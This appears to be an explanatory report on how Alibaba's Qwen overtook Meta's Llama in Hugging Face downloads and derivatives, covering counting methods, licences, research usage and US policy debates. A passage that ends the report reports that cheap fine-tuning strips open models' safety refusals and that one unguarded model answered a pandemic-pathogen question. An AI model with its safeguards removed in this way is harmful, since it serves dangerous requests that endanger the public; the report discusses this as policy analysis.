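# How Chinese Open-Weight Models Overtook Llama on Hugging Face, and the Argument Over What It Means

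## Why did developers move from Llama to Qwen?

In the summer of 2025, Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, passed Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of open-weight language models on Hugging Face. By then developers were already building more new models on Qwen than on any other family.

### What an open-weight model is

A language model computes output text from input text using numbers called parameters, or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on a great deal of text. A model's size is usually given as its parameter count, so an "8B" model has eight billion parameters. Size largely determines who can run a model. At the usual two bytes per parameter, an 8B model needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, which one good graphics card can supply, while a 405B model needs more than 800. Compression reduces the memory needed. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source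 Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) describes how Meta's engineers shrank a 30B model from about 55 gigabytes to under 20, partly by storing each weight in four bits.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and alter them, whereas the weights of a closed model stay on the company's servers and customers send their text there. An open-source model, strictly speaking, also comes with its code and enough information about its training data for others to study and rebuild it. Meta and Alibaba call their models open source, but neither publishes the training data, so Llama and Qwen are open-weight models.

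The Hugging Face Hub is the main international website for publishing and downloading such models, and many of the models developers upload there are modified versions of ones they downloaded. For example, an insurance company that wants a model to answer questions about its policies might download an 8B model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a few thousand of the company's own documents. The company can adjust all the weights, or leave them unchanged and train a small add-on called an adapter, which takes far less computing power. (For the 30B Meta model, Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives a practical minimum of one data-centre processor for an adapter and eight for full fine-tuning.) The result is called a derivative, and the 8B model is its base model. The company can run the derivative on its own computers, so its customers' data stay in-house.

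### From Mistral to Llama to Qwen

Most developers start from the same few base models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a measurement study of about 1,500 open models, traces how their choice changed. The French company Mistral led in late 2023, and its Mistral 7B and Mixtral models accounted for 57% of new derivatives that December. Meta took over in 2024 with Llama 3 in April and the more popular Llama 3.1 in July. Lambert and Brand regard Alibaba's release of Qwen2.5 in September 2024 as the pivotal moment, because Qwen's share of new derivatives began to climb then. The Hangzhou company DeepSeek followed with V3 in December and R1 in January 2025, the latter a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen3.

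Nathan Lambert, one of the two authors, had already compared the families generation by generation in August 2025 in Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, the founding essay of his ATOM Project, a campaign for leading open models built in the United States. According to the essay, the Llama 2 models had about 60 million downloads and the early Qwen models had 10 million, even though the Qwen generation had twice as many models. One generation later, both families were above 120 million, and Llama 3 led Qwen2.5 by only about 20 million. That comparison somewhat favors Meta, since Llama 3 came out five months before Qwen2.5.

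### The reasons, and how good the evidence is

Lambert and Brand counted what developers did but did not ask them why, so the developers' motives have to be inferred from what the companies offered, what a few practitioners wrote and the order of events. Some of the usual explanations are better supported than others.

The best-supported explanation is Qwen's range of sizes. In September, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen2.5 in seven sizes, from 0.5B to 72B. It said users wanted models of 10B to 30B for commercial products and of about 3B for phones, so it had added 3B, 14B and 32B versions. Llama 3.1 came in 8B, 70B and 405B. Meta added 1B and 3B text models with Llama 3.2 the same month, but still had no text-only model between 8B and 70B. Qwen3 later came in eight sizes. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Qwen 3 offers a case study* that these covered every size he generally cared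 about. He said the two smallest should run on an iPhone and the 32B would fit on his 64-gigabyte Mac with room to spare.

Download figures support this. In Lambert and Brand's May 2026 ranking by size class, the four most downloaded models between 1B and 5B are all Qwen. Between 10B and 50B, five of the top ten are Qwen models or their derivatives, while Meta's only entries are an 11B image-and-text model and a 13B model from the Llama 2 generation. But between 7B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B still ranks first, with 152 million downloads to 134 million for its Qwen2.5 rival. Developers evidently kept using Llama where Meta had a good model of the right size.

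Licences are a more doubtful case. Most Qwen models carry Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work with very few conditions. Meta wrote its own. Fortune (2023) reported that the Llama 2 licence obliged any company with more than 700 million monthly users to seek Meta's permission, and Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* keeps that clause. It can only ever have touched a handful of firms. The other terms, which Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains, reach much further:

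- A developer who builds a product on Llama must display "Built with Llama" prominently.
- A developer who trains another model with Llama's help and distributes it must begin that model's name with "Llama". Before Llama 3.1, Meta did not allow such training at all.
- From Llama 3.2 on, companies based in the European Union may not build on the multimodal models, those that handle images as well as text.

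A small firm without a lawyer could reasonably prefer Apache 2.0 to Llama's terms, and the ATOM essay counts Qwen's simpler terms as one less barrier to adoption. But the Qwen team did not release the 3B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5 under Apache 2.0, and *More, Better Open Source Options*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that commercial users of those two needed a special arrangement. The instruction-tuned 3B model still reached 89 million downloads, more than any Llama model in its class. Alibaba's licensing advantage became consistent only with Qwen3, whose eight models are all under Apache 2.0. Lambert seems unsure whether Llama's own licence helped or hurt it. His 2025 essay says Llama succeeded despite a restrictive licence, whereas the report he wrote with Brand a year later attributes Llama 3's success partly to a permissive one. Nobody has shown that licence terms led many developers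 to switch.

Commentators also credit the pace of Alibaba's releases. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes Qwen as a constantly expanding, frequently updated family that developers reused as a component in one system after another. But Llama kept a similar pace until April 2025. Between April and September 2024, Meta released Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2, while the Qwen team's release log shows Qwen2 in June and Qwen2.5 in September. After April 2025, Meta released no open model for more than a year, while Alibaba updated its largest Qwen3 model twice in one week of July 2025 and released Qwen3.5 the following February. Pace may well explain why Qwen's lead kept growing, but it doesn't explain well how Qwen caught up.

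In Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from early 2026, Lambert wrote that developers adopt Chinese open models mainly because they are the smartest available, and he treated licences, sizes and documentation as secondary. Benchmarks support the premise that the Chinese models were the smartest. In July 2024 Llama 3 was ahead of every Chinese open model. In December 2024 the best Chinese open model passed the best American one on Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better. By August 2025 the ten highest-ranked open models there were all Chinese. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released that month, fell just short of retaking the lead for the United States on a separate index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

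It is less certain that the Arena rankings explain Qwen's downloads. The model that passed Llama on Arena was DeepSeek V3, which is far too large for an ordinary computer, while about three quarters of the downloads in the ATOM data are of models under 10B parameters. A developer choosing a 3B model for a phone gains nothing directly from V3's ranking. Qwen's share of derivatives had also begun to rise three months before V3 came out. Quality at a given size matters more for Qwen, but the early evidence for it comes largely from Alibaba. Its *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) says that the 72B Qwen model was competitive with Meta's 405B model. If that is even roughly right, developers could get similar results with much less hardware, and size and quality are hard to separate as reasons for switching. Lambert and Brand add that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption,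 because people choosing a new model tend to take the best one.

DeepSeek probably also helped Qwen. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (2026) argues that R1 mattered less for its scores than for what others could do with it, since DeepSeek published its training methods and used the MIT licence, which is about as permissive as Apache 2.0. Companies that had relied on closed models began to put R1 straight into their products. DeepSeek also trained smaller models on R1's output, using both Qwen and Llama as bases. By May 2026, the 32B version built on Qwen had 24.7 million downloads and the 70B version built on Llama had 4.6 million, though smaller models usually get more downloads anyway.

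R1 also set off a wave of research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a mathematics problem or programming task, a program checks the answer, and training strengthens whatever produced correct answers. The ATOM essay reports that researchers did most of this work on Qwen because it was already strong in mathematics and code. Lambert gives no count of papers, so the claim rests on his word as someone who works in the field, but it is plausible. Researchers who repeatedly download a model and publish their variants will add substantially to its Hugging Face statistics.

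Llama 4 often gets the blame for the move. Its release in April 2025 brought allegations that Meta had trained it on the test questions, though a Meta executive of the time denied this outright (Fortune, July 2026). Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* dates Meta's loss of standing in open weights to this reception. Developers did not take to the model, and in Lambert and Brand's May 2026 ranking no Llama 4 model makes the top ten in any size class, while several Llama 2 models, by then almost three years old, still do.

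Developers had started to leave Llama in the autumn of 2024, so Llama 4 is better understood as Meta's failure to win them back than as the reason they left. In a much-quoted figure from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models hosted by many companies, Llama's share of the text processed by open models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero in August. The zero overstates the fall, because OpenRouter supplied data only for the ten most used open models each month, and no Llama model was among them in August. The fall also began three months before Llama 4 was released, and by June DeepSeek's V3 and R1 had taken as much as 75.6% of the total. The timing therefore fits DeepSeek as the cause at least as well as it fits Llama 4.

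The ATOM essay is more forgiving of Meta, arguing that the only American company competing against five Chinese laboratories could not be expected to win every time. This may explain how the United States lost its lead, but it explains less about why Llama lost to Qwen, since each is a single company's model family.

### Meta closes its models, then reopens some

Meta at first retreated from open models. On 30 July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Its next major model, Muse Spark, came out of a reorganised laboratory in April 2026 and was closed. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) offered a private preview to selected partners only and expressed hope of opening later versions. Fortune (2026) noted that Muse Spark was therefore more proprietary than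 the paid models of Meta's rivals, which any customer could buy. Llama got no further updates, but at the start of 2026 it was still by far the most downloaded Western model family.

Meta returned on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30B model small enough, once compressed, to run on a personal computer with a single consumer graphics card. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) gives its licence as Apache 2.0, which Alibaba had been using all along. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed it as an improvement on the "janky Llama licenses of old". Meta had also roughly caught up with Alibaba on quality at this size. In the results that Hugging Face reproduced, Muse Glimmer beat Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B on 12 of 22 capability tests and lost the other 10. It did better at research with online tools and worse at operating a computer.

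Zuckerberg published an essay the same day arguing against concentrating control of advanced AI in a few companies or governments. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reported that he also promised developers access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. Meta followed through on 15 October with Muse Spark Open, an 816B model that uses 42 billion of its parameters at a time. The title of Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), does not claim that the model beats the Chinese ones. Meta released this model, its strongest open one, under a new Muse Model License rather than extending Apache 2.0 to it. The license has "limited commercial terms" and is free for many developers but not all. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) refers to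 these limits in its headline.

Running it at home takes two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. The newest Llama models under 10B parameters, the size most people download, still date from 2024.

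## What do the download and derivative counts show?

The main public counts all show that Chinese open-weight models had passed American ones by late 2025. The size of the lead varies widely, mostly because the counts measure different things.

### The ATOM Report's count

Lambert and Brand follow about 1,500 models that read and write text. They leave out image generators and embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search. Leaving these out greatly lowers their download total. One small embedding model had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of a Hugging Face report. That is more than Lambert and Brand count for the whole Qwen family from late 2023 to March 2026.

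They count any request for a model's files as a download, whether it comes from a person or a program. Hugging Face gave them monthly figures for six leading developers up to 10 July 2025, and since then their own software has recorded the totals for every public model each day. They removed unusual spikes from the older figures with a standard test, which sets aside the quarter of a model's days with the most downloads and the quarter with the fewest, then measures the range of the rest. If the remaining days range from 10,000 to 14,000 downloads, the test flags any day above 24,000, which is 14,000 plus 2.5 times the 4,000 difference. They assign each developer to the country where it has its headquarters.

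By this count China passed the United States in late July 2025. In March 2026 Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, American models 723 million and European ones 163 million. A year earlier the United States had led China by 177 million to 97 million. Qwen accounts for most of the change. It led Llama by 325.4 million to 323.7 million in the September 2025 figures, which run to the end of August, and by 942.1 million to 476.0 million in March 2026. Developers were still downloading Llama, whose total grew by almost half in those six months.

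The date when Qwen took the lead is less certain than the overall trend. Its first lead was only about half a percent, and it appeared within weeks of the switch from filtered to unfiltered figures. The unfiltered figures include download spikes that filtering had removed, so some of the growth after August 2025 may come from the change of method. Lambert and Brand also give two totals for the models they track, 2.04 billion and "over 3 billion", and the filtering may explain part of the difference. But none of this could explain the size of Qwen's lead by the winter. In December 2025 alone, Qwen had 87.5 million downloads, compared with 61.3 million for Llama, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia and three other developers combined.

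Lambert and Brand identify derivatives by a label in which uploaders name the base model. They exclude derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that only change the file format so the model can run on a personal computer. Qwen's share of each month's new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11%.

Lambert and Brand write that Qwen was the leading base model in June 2024, but that date looks unreliable. Elsewhere they attribute that month's jump mostly to spam that got through their filter, and they show Meta leading in the second half of the year. Qwen's 69% share in February 2026 may also be somewhat high, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. They describe Qwen's usual share from May 2025 to March 2026 more cautiously, as 40% or more and growing slowly. All Chinese developers together had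 70% in February 2026, so Qwen accounted for almost all of China's lead in derivatives.

### A stricter count gives a much smaller lead

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal logs to study 851,000 models of every type, including image and speech models. It counts only one download per user per day and excludes downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps loading old models that hardly anyone uses. For models created between August 2024 and August 2025, it finds that China had 17.1% of downloads and the United States 15.8%. DeepSeek had 9.6% and Qwen only 4.6%.

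These counting rules make a large difference. Suppose a software company's automated test downloads a small Qwen model 1,000 times a day, while a cloud company copies a large DeepSeek model to its own servers once and uses it to serve millions of customers. In a year, the test adds 365,000 downloads to a raw count and the cloud company adds one. The ATOM filter would not reduce the test's count, because a steady 1,000 downloads a day contains no spikes. Longpre and colleagues would count the test 365 times in the model's first year and then stop counting it. This is a great improvement, but the test would still count 365 times as much as the cloud company.

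Such tests are common. Longpre and colleagues mention vLLM, a popular program for running models, whose tests automatically download OPT-125M, a small model that few people otherwise use. Repeated requests of this kind seem to make up most of the raw traffic. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* gives 36.45 billion downloads for those 50 accounts as of October 2025. After removing repeats, Longpre and colleagues count 2.2 billion for all 851,000 models over five years.

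Removing repeat downloads probably explains much of DeepSeek's lead over Qwen in these results. Automated systems mostly fetch small models, which are Qwen's strength, while many people downloaded DeepSeek's R1 after it became famous. Repackaged copies also make the ranking harder to interpret. A community group that converts other developers' models for use on personal computers had 16.4% of recent downloads, which the ranking credits to the group instead of the companies that trained the models.

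The age limit also affects the comparison between countries. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, just too early for the one-year ranking, while Qwen2.5 came out two months later and counts in full. China led by only 1.3 percentage points, so it's quite possible that a slightly earlier starting date would have put the United States ahead.

### Where the 41% comes from

Hugging Face (2026) reported in the spring that Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads, more than twice the share that Longpre and colleagues found. According to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, the period was February 2025 to February 2026, and the American share was 36.5%. The later dates explain some of the difference between the two estimates of the Chinese share, since Qwen's downloads grew quickly in the autumn and winter.

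Most of the difference probably arises because the two percentages are calculated from different totals. Longpre and colleagues attribute 57.6% of recent downloads to individual users and online groups that belong to no country. Hugging Face also says that models from such developers account for about half of all downloads. China and the United States could hardly have 77.5% between them unless Hugging Face excluded these downloads or credited them to the countries of the base models. Excluding them from Longpre and colleagues' figures raises China's share from 17% to 40% and the American share to 37%, very close to what Hugging Face published. If this inference is right, the 17% and the 41% describe much the same situation.

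The ATOM data show a wider lead over nearly the same year. Chinese models received 62% of the downloads added between March 2025 and March 2026, and American models received 32%. Lambert and Brand count only language models, where Qwen and DeepSeek are strongest, and they include all repeat downloads. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) provide a useful check because they used the public dashboard of Longpre and colleagues, which keeps the one-year limit but does not remove repeat downloads. They found that in 2025 Chinese models received over 45% of the downloads of recently uploaded models.

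### The 2026 figures and Alibaba's claims

In its summer report of 14 August 2026, Hugging Face counted 2,045 million Qwen downloads in the first seven months of the year, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026). Qwen averaged about 290 million downloads a month, nearly twice what Lambert and Brand had counted in February. Qwen's growth may explain part of the increase, but the two counts use different methods, so it would be a mistake to treat them as one series.

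The report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 4.7 times as many as of Llama, and 82,506 of Google's models. Developers had added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the seven months, so the growth did not depend on a few big launches. Unlike the ATOM Report, Hugging Face apparently includes copies in other file formats. The AI Wire mentions 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers, which would be almost a fifth of the total. By the end of November, the number of Qwen derivatives had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on Hugging Face's fall report.

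In an emailed statement in August, Alibaba claimed considerably higher figures for Qwen, with over 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derivatives. Rai (2026) wrote in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that the downloads had accumulated in the past six months. If so, the claim is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's count of 2,045 million in seven months, and TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* treats the difference as an exaggeration. But eWeek describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total across all platforms, as does CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), which reproduces a China Daily article. The platforms include ModelScope, Alibaba's site for sharing models.

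The cumulative reading is more plausible. The ATOM figures imply that Qwen had very roughly 700 million downloads at the start of 2026. Adding Hugging Face's count for the year gives about 2.7 billion on the Hub alone, and ModelScope downloads could easily account for the rest. If so, Alibaba's figure is believable, but it isn't comparable to the 227 million for Meta, which covers one platform and seven months.

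Alibaba's figure of 300,000 derivatives is harder to check. In its spring report, Hugging Face counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives, but over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. Alibaba may have used a similarly loose definition, which in August would have given roughly 270,000 on the Hub, before adding any on ModelScope.

### Do people use the models they download?

Lambert and Brand acknowledge that downloads are not the same as use, but say that all the available usage data correlate strongly with downloads and show the same trends. Their claim holds up fairly well for countries but much less well for companies.

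The first difficulty is that models under 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of the ATOM downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia and three Chinese developers combined. Small models are cheap to run and useful for simple tasks, so much of this demand is surely real. But programmers also use them in automated tests, so some downloads may not reflect real demand. Such testing may raise Qwen's count more than Llama's, because Meta requires people to accept its terms before downloading a Llama model, which is inconvenient for automated systems. No one seems to have measured the size of this effect.

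OpenRouter's data avoid the problem because they measure the text that models process. Among open models there, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. The rise was even larger than in downloads, but most of it did not come from Qwen. In January 2026 DeepSeek had 31.1% and the phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2%, nearly all of it from a 309B model released the month before. Chinese models had 72.7% in total, so Qwen and all the other Chinese developers together had less than 15%.

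OpenRouter's data also has serious weaknesses. Counting only each month's top ten open models undercounts a company like Alibaba, whose users are spread across dozens of models. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter but decided against it because its users and selection of models are limited and it favours models people can't easily get through another service. It also misses anyone who runs a model on their own machine, which is what Qwen's small models are good for. DeepSeek's lead on OpenRouter therefore doesn't contradict Qwen's lead on Hugging Face. The ATOM downloads show a similar division, with DeepSeek taking 47% of downloads of models above 250 billion parameters and Qwen taking 44% of downloads of those below 10 billion.

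### Comparing models of the same size and age

Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM, to stop small and old models from dominating every comparison. For a model *m*, *t* days after its release, the score is

RAM(*m*, *t*) = D(*m*, *t*) / C₁₀(*b*, *t*)

where D is the model's cumulative downloads and C₁₀ is the tenth-highest figure among models in the same size class, *b*, at the same age. A score above 1 means that the model is doing better than the tenth most popular model of its size did at that point. They chose tenth place over the average because one runaway success can pull an average up enormously.

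OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 21.5 million downloads after 180 days. The tenth-placed model between 100 and 250 billion parameters had a little over a million, which gives gpt-oss-120b a score of 20.3. After 60 days its score was 13.7, compared with 11.0 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and 6.7 for the Qwen3.5 model of similar size. So when American companies released good large models, developers adopted them faster than Qwen's, which the cumulative totals don't show. This size class was not very competitive, though. In May 2026 gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads and the runner-up, an older Mistral model, had 6.1 million.

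RAM corrects for size and age, but it still depends on raw downloads. DeepSeek V3.2 had only 648,000 downloads after 90 days, a score of 0.59, and Lambert and Brand list it among the models that underperformed. Yet their ranking of 23 May 2026 puts it fourth in the largest size class with 16 million, so it must have gained some 15 million downloads in less than three months. Developers may have discovered it late, but a few automated systems could just as well have caused the jump, and the RAM score would be the same either way.

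### What researchers use

Research papers provide a better test because each paper counts once, however often its authors downloaded the model. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million full-text articles for the names of language models. He trained classifiers to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one, and to remove disclosures that a chatbot helped with the writing. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

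Papers that use a single model family are the most informative, because researchers who compare many models will include the popular ones anyway. In the first half of 2026, Qwen appeared in 22.0% of these single-family papers, Llama in 8.6%, down from a peak of 12.0% in 2025, and DeepSeek in 3.0%. OpenAI's GPT models, most of them closed, still led with 44.2%. Among papers that used several families, Qwen appeared in 62.1% and Llama in 41.3%. Qwen therefore leads Llama among researchers too, but its lead of about two and a half to one in single-family papers is far smaller than its nine-to-one lead in Hugging Face's 2026 downloads.

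It also depends heavily on where the researchers work. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of single-family papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Of the papers with no visible link, 18.5% used other open-weight models, twice the share that used Chinese ones. This evidence suggests that Qwen had overtaken Llama in world science largely because of researchers at Chinese institutions, and that Western open models were still ahead elsewhere.

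That conclusion is uncertain because Dunivin could identify the country of a first or last author for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen, a much lower rate than for papers using closed models. If many of the authors whose country is unknown work outside China, the 9.2% is too low. Papers also appear months after the research, and scientists aren't typical users.

### What nobody counts

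No comparable figures exist for business use. A bank that runs Qwen on its own servers, or a cloud company that serves it to thousands of customers, appears in the public data as a few downloads or not at all. Alibaba and its competitors know how much text their own services process, but once someone has downloaded a model, even its developer can't see how much they use it.

No public source breaks down Qwen's downloads by country, and the indirect evidence is contradictory. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* describes the Hub as inaccessible in China, which would suggest that most of the demand comes from abroad. But Hugging Face, which can see where requests come from, reports that people typically use models most in the regions that developed them.

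## Should the United States build more open models?

Nathan Lambert first called for American investment in open models under the name "American DeepSeek Project". On 4 August 2025 he relaunched it as the ATOM Project, which he described as a community movement that people could join by signing their names. The founding essay in Interconnects called for at least one American lab devoted to open models, with 10,000 or more leading GPUs, the processors used to train AI. At roughly $30,000 each, the processors alone would cost about $300 million. Further down, the essay calls for several such labs, so that they can learn from each other and the effort can survive if one fails. The ATOM Project's website now includes "multiple labs" in its main request.

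Lambert wanted these laboratories to build models that matched the best in the world, with 200 to 600 billion parameters or more. He also wanted smaller versions for less powerful devices, including phones. Ideally, the laboratories would also publish the training data and code, which would make the models open source in the strict sense. He argued that dividing the processors among many small projects would produce no leading model, and he wanted results within 6 to 12 months.

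### The argument for the ATOM Project

The essay argues that AI research depends on open models and that researchers choose the best ones available. It says the best were by then Chinese, so American research, and eventually American industry, would come to depend on a rival country.

Only some research depends on open models, since OpenAI's mostly closed GPT models still led Dunivin's count of research papers. A sociologist who wants to sort survey answers can pay for a closed model, but someone studying how training changes a model needs the weights. Lambert is mainly concerned with the second kind of researcher. His main historical example is the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, but it doesn't quite fit his argument. Google shared it chiefly by publishing the method, which a company can do without releasing its best weights.

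The claim that researchers choose the best model is weaker, because Dunivin's data suggest that researchers outside China still used other open-weight models more often than Chinese ones.

The evidence that the best open models are Chinese is much better. Arena's users ranked Chinese models highest among open ones when Lambert wrote. Little had changed by November 2026, when the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of these models. In the ranking the committees consulted, the highest-ranked American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

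The hardest part of the argument to establish is that using Chinese models makes Americans dependent on China. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed an agreement with one. DoorDash, which had deployed 25 Chinese model families, told the committees that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately.

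That dependence is fairly mild. If Alibaba stopped releasing models, Airbnb's assistant would keep working, though it would gradually fall behind. Researchers are more exposed than companies, because they need new models to study and can't replace an open model with a closed one.

### What the government has done

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, less than two weeks before Lambert's essay. The plan says open models have geostrategic value because they could become global standards in business and academic research. It leaves the decision to release a model to the developer and says the government should create a supportive environment. Its specific measures mostly concern access, such as making it easier for start-ups and academics to get computing power. Lambert welcomed the plan's tone, but the plan doesn't commit the government to paying for a leading open model.

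In August 2025 the National Science Foundation awarded $75 million to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, to build fully open models for science, and Nvidia added $77 million. The Department of Energy later started the Genesis Open Models Initiative to promote open-weight models. A bill in Congress, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, would direct the Commerce Department to identify barriers to the use of American open models and help remove them. The Office of Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), who sponsored the bill, announced on 1 September that it had passed a House subcommittee.

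### What American companies have released

Private companies did far more. OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, the day after Lambert's essay appeared. In November 2025 the ATOM Project's website listed 13 American groups that were building open models or had promised to. It described Ai2's Olmo 3 32B Think as the best fully open reasoning model and Nvidia, which makes the Nemotron models, as arguably the American leader in open models after Llama 4.

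The same list revises the essay's picture of Meta competing almost alone. According to the website, the United States had about as many laboratories releasing good open models as China, roughly 20, but many of the American models were smaller and had more restrictive licences. By then, the United States was short of large models with simple licences.

Larger models arrived in 2026. The start-up Thinking Machines released Inkling in July. In October Meta released Muse Spark Open, and another start-up, Reflection AI, released Beam, which has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them at a time. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reported that Nvidia had already invested about $800 million in Reflection. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reported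 that Amazon presented Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models, but that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on two coding tests.

These releases had made little difference to the download totals by March 2026. Lambert and Brand count about 56 million downloads for the newer American entrants up to then, fewer than Qwen had in December 2025 alone. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the count ends before Inkling, Muse Spark Open, Beam and Ergo came out, and gpt-oss-120b did very well against models of its own size and age.

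Hugging Face found that most of the large open models American organisations released in 2026 build on Chinese ones, which is more worrying for Lambert's side. American companies also build closed products on Chinese models. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its programming tool Cursor, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only when an outside developer recognised it. An American label is therefore little evidence of whether American companies can train a strong model from scratch, which was Lambert's original concern.

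### Who will pay for open models?

Building a leading model costs much more than its final training run. Lambert (2026), in *How open model ecosystems compound*, cites estimates from Ai2 and the research group Epoch AI that about 80% of the computing goes into research and development. On that estimate, a model whose final run costs $20 million needs another $80 million of experiments. Chinese laboratories publish detailed reports, so each can skip some experiments that others have already done. Lambert thinks this lets them keep going longer than outsiders expect, and he wants American open developers to form a consortium to share costs in a similar way.

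American open models rely heavily on Nvidia for now. In Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, Lambert cites a reported $26 billion in Nvidia spending on open models, more than 300 times what the National Science Foundation gave Ai2. Nvidia sells processors, so it profits if thousands of companies train and run their own models instead of buying from OpenAI or Anthropic. Lambert warns that this spending has to pay off within a few years, or some other company has to find a way to make money from open models. A few developers are trying licences that give them a share of the revenue when others sell products built on their models.

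If the $26 billion figure is even roughly right, Nvidia alone has far exceeded the computing budget Lambert asked for in 2025, yet Qwen's lead has kept growing. The new models may need more time, but the lack of 10,000 processors clearly wasn't the only problem.

Lambert himself no longer expects open models to match closed ones everywhere. He thinks they will most likely be used for specialised work, such as repetitive tasks on a company's private data, while closed models continue to dominate the most valuable markets, including software engineering and drug discovery. This weakens the case for spending public money to build the best model in the world, but not the case for building good small and medium-sized models, which are the ones most people download.

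### The safety objection

A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can change the model or cut off a customer. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model and that users can get around its safeguards by fine-tuning it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made much the same argument, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

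Removing the safeguards is cheap. The House committees cite a test in which the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu refused about 95% of harmful requests before it was modified, and between 3% and 6% after modifications costing an estimated $4,400. Tech Policy Press reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model without guardrails how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and the model answered. The example doesn't show whether the instructions would have worked or how much the model would have helped a real attacker.

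The evidence is more specific for hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's model could build complete exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw, about as well as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview, a closed American model, had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House committees conclude that the US can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. But a five-month gap is well within the British estimate, so the two findings agree better than the committees' wording suggests.

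Supporters of open models accept part of the objection. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter signed by 25 organisations including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face, concedes that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. It replies that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find and fix weaknesses. This is only partly convincing, since defenders can often buy closed models that are months ahead of anything an attacker can download. The argument is more convincing when a company withholds its strongest model from general sale, as happened with Mythos Preview.

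The danger added by an American release depends largely on what attackers can already get. If a Chinese model with the same abilities is on Hugging Face, the release adds little. An American model well ahead of the Chinese ones would add much more, because defenders would have fewer months to prepare. The objection therefore applies mainly to Lambert's wish for the best models in the world, and hardly at all to a 7B research model or a large model that only catches up with Qwen.

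### Proposals for supporting American models

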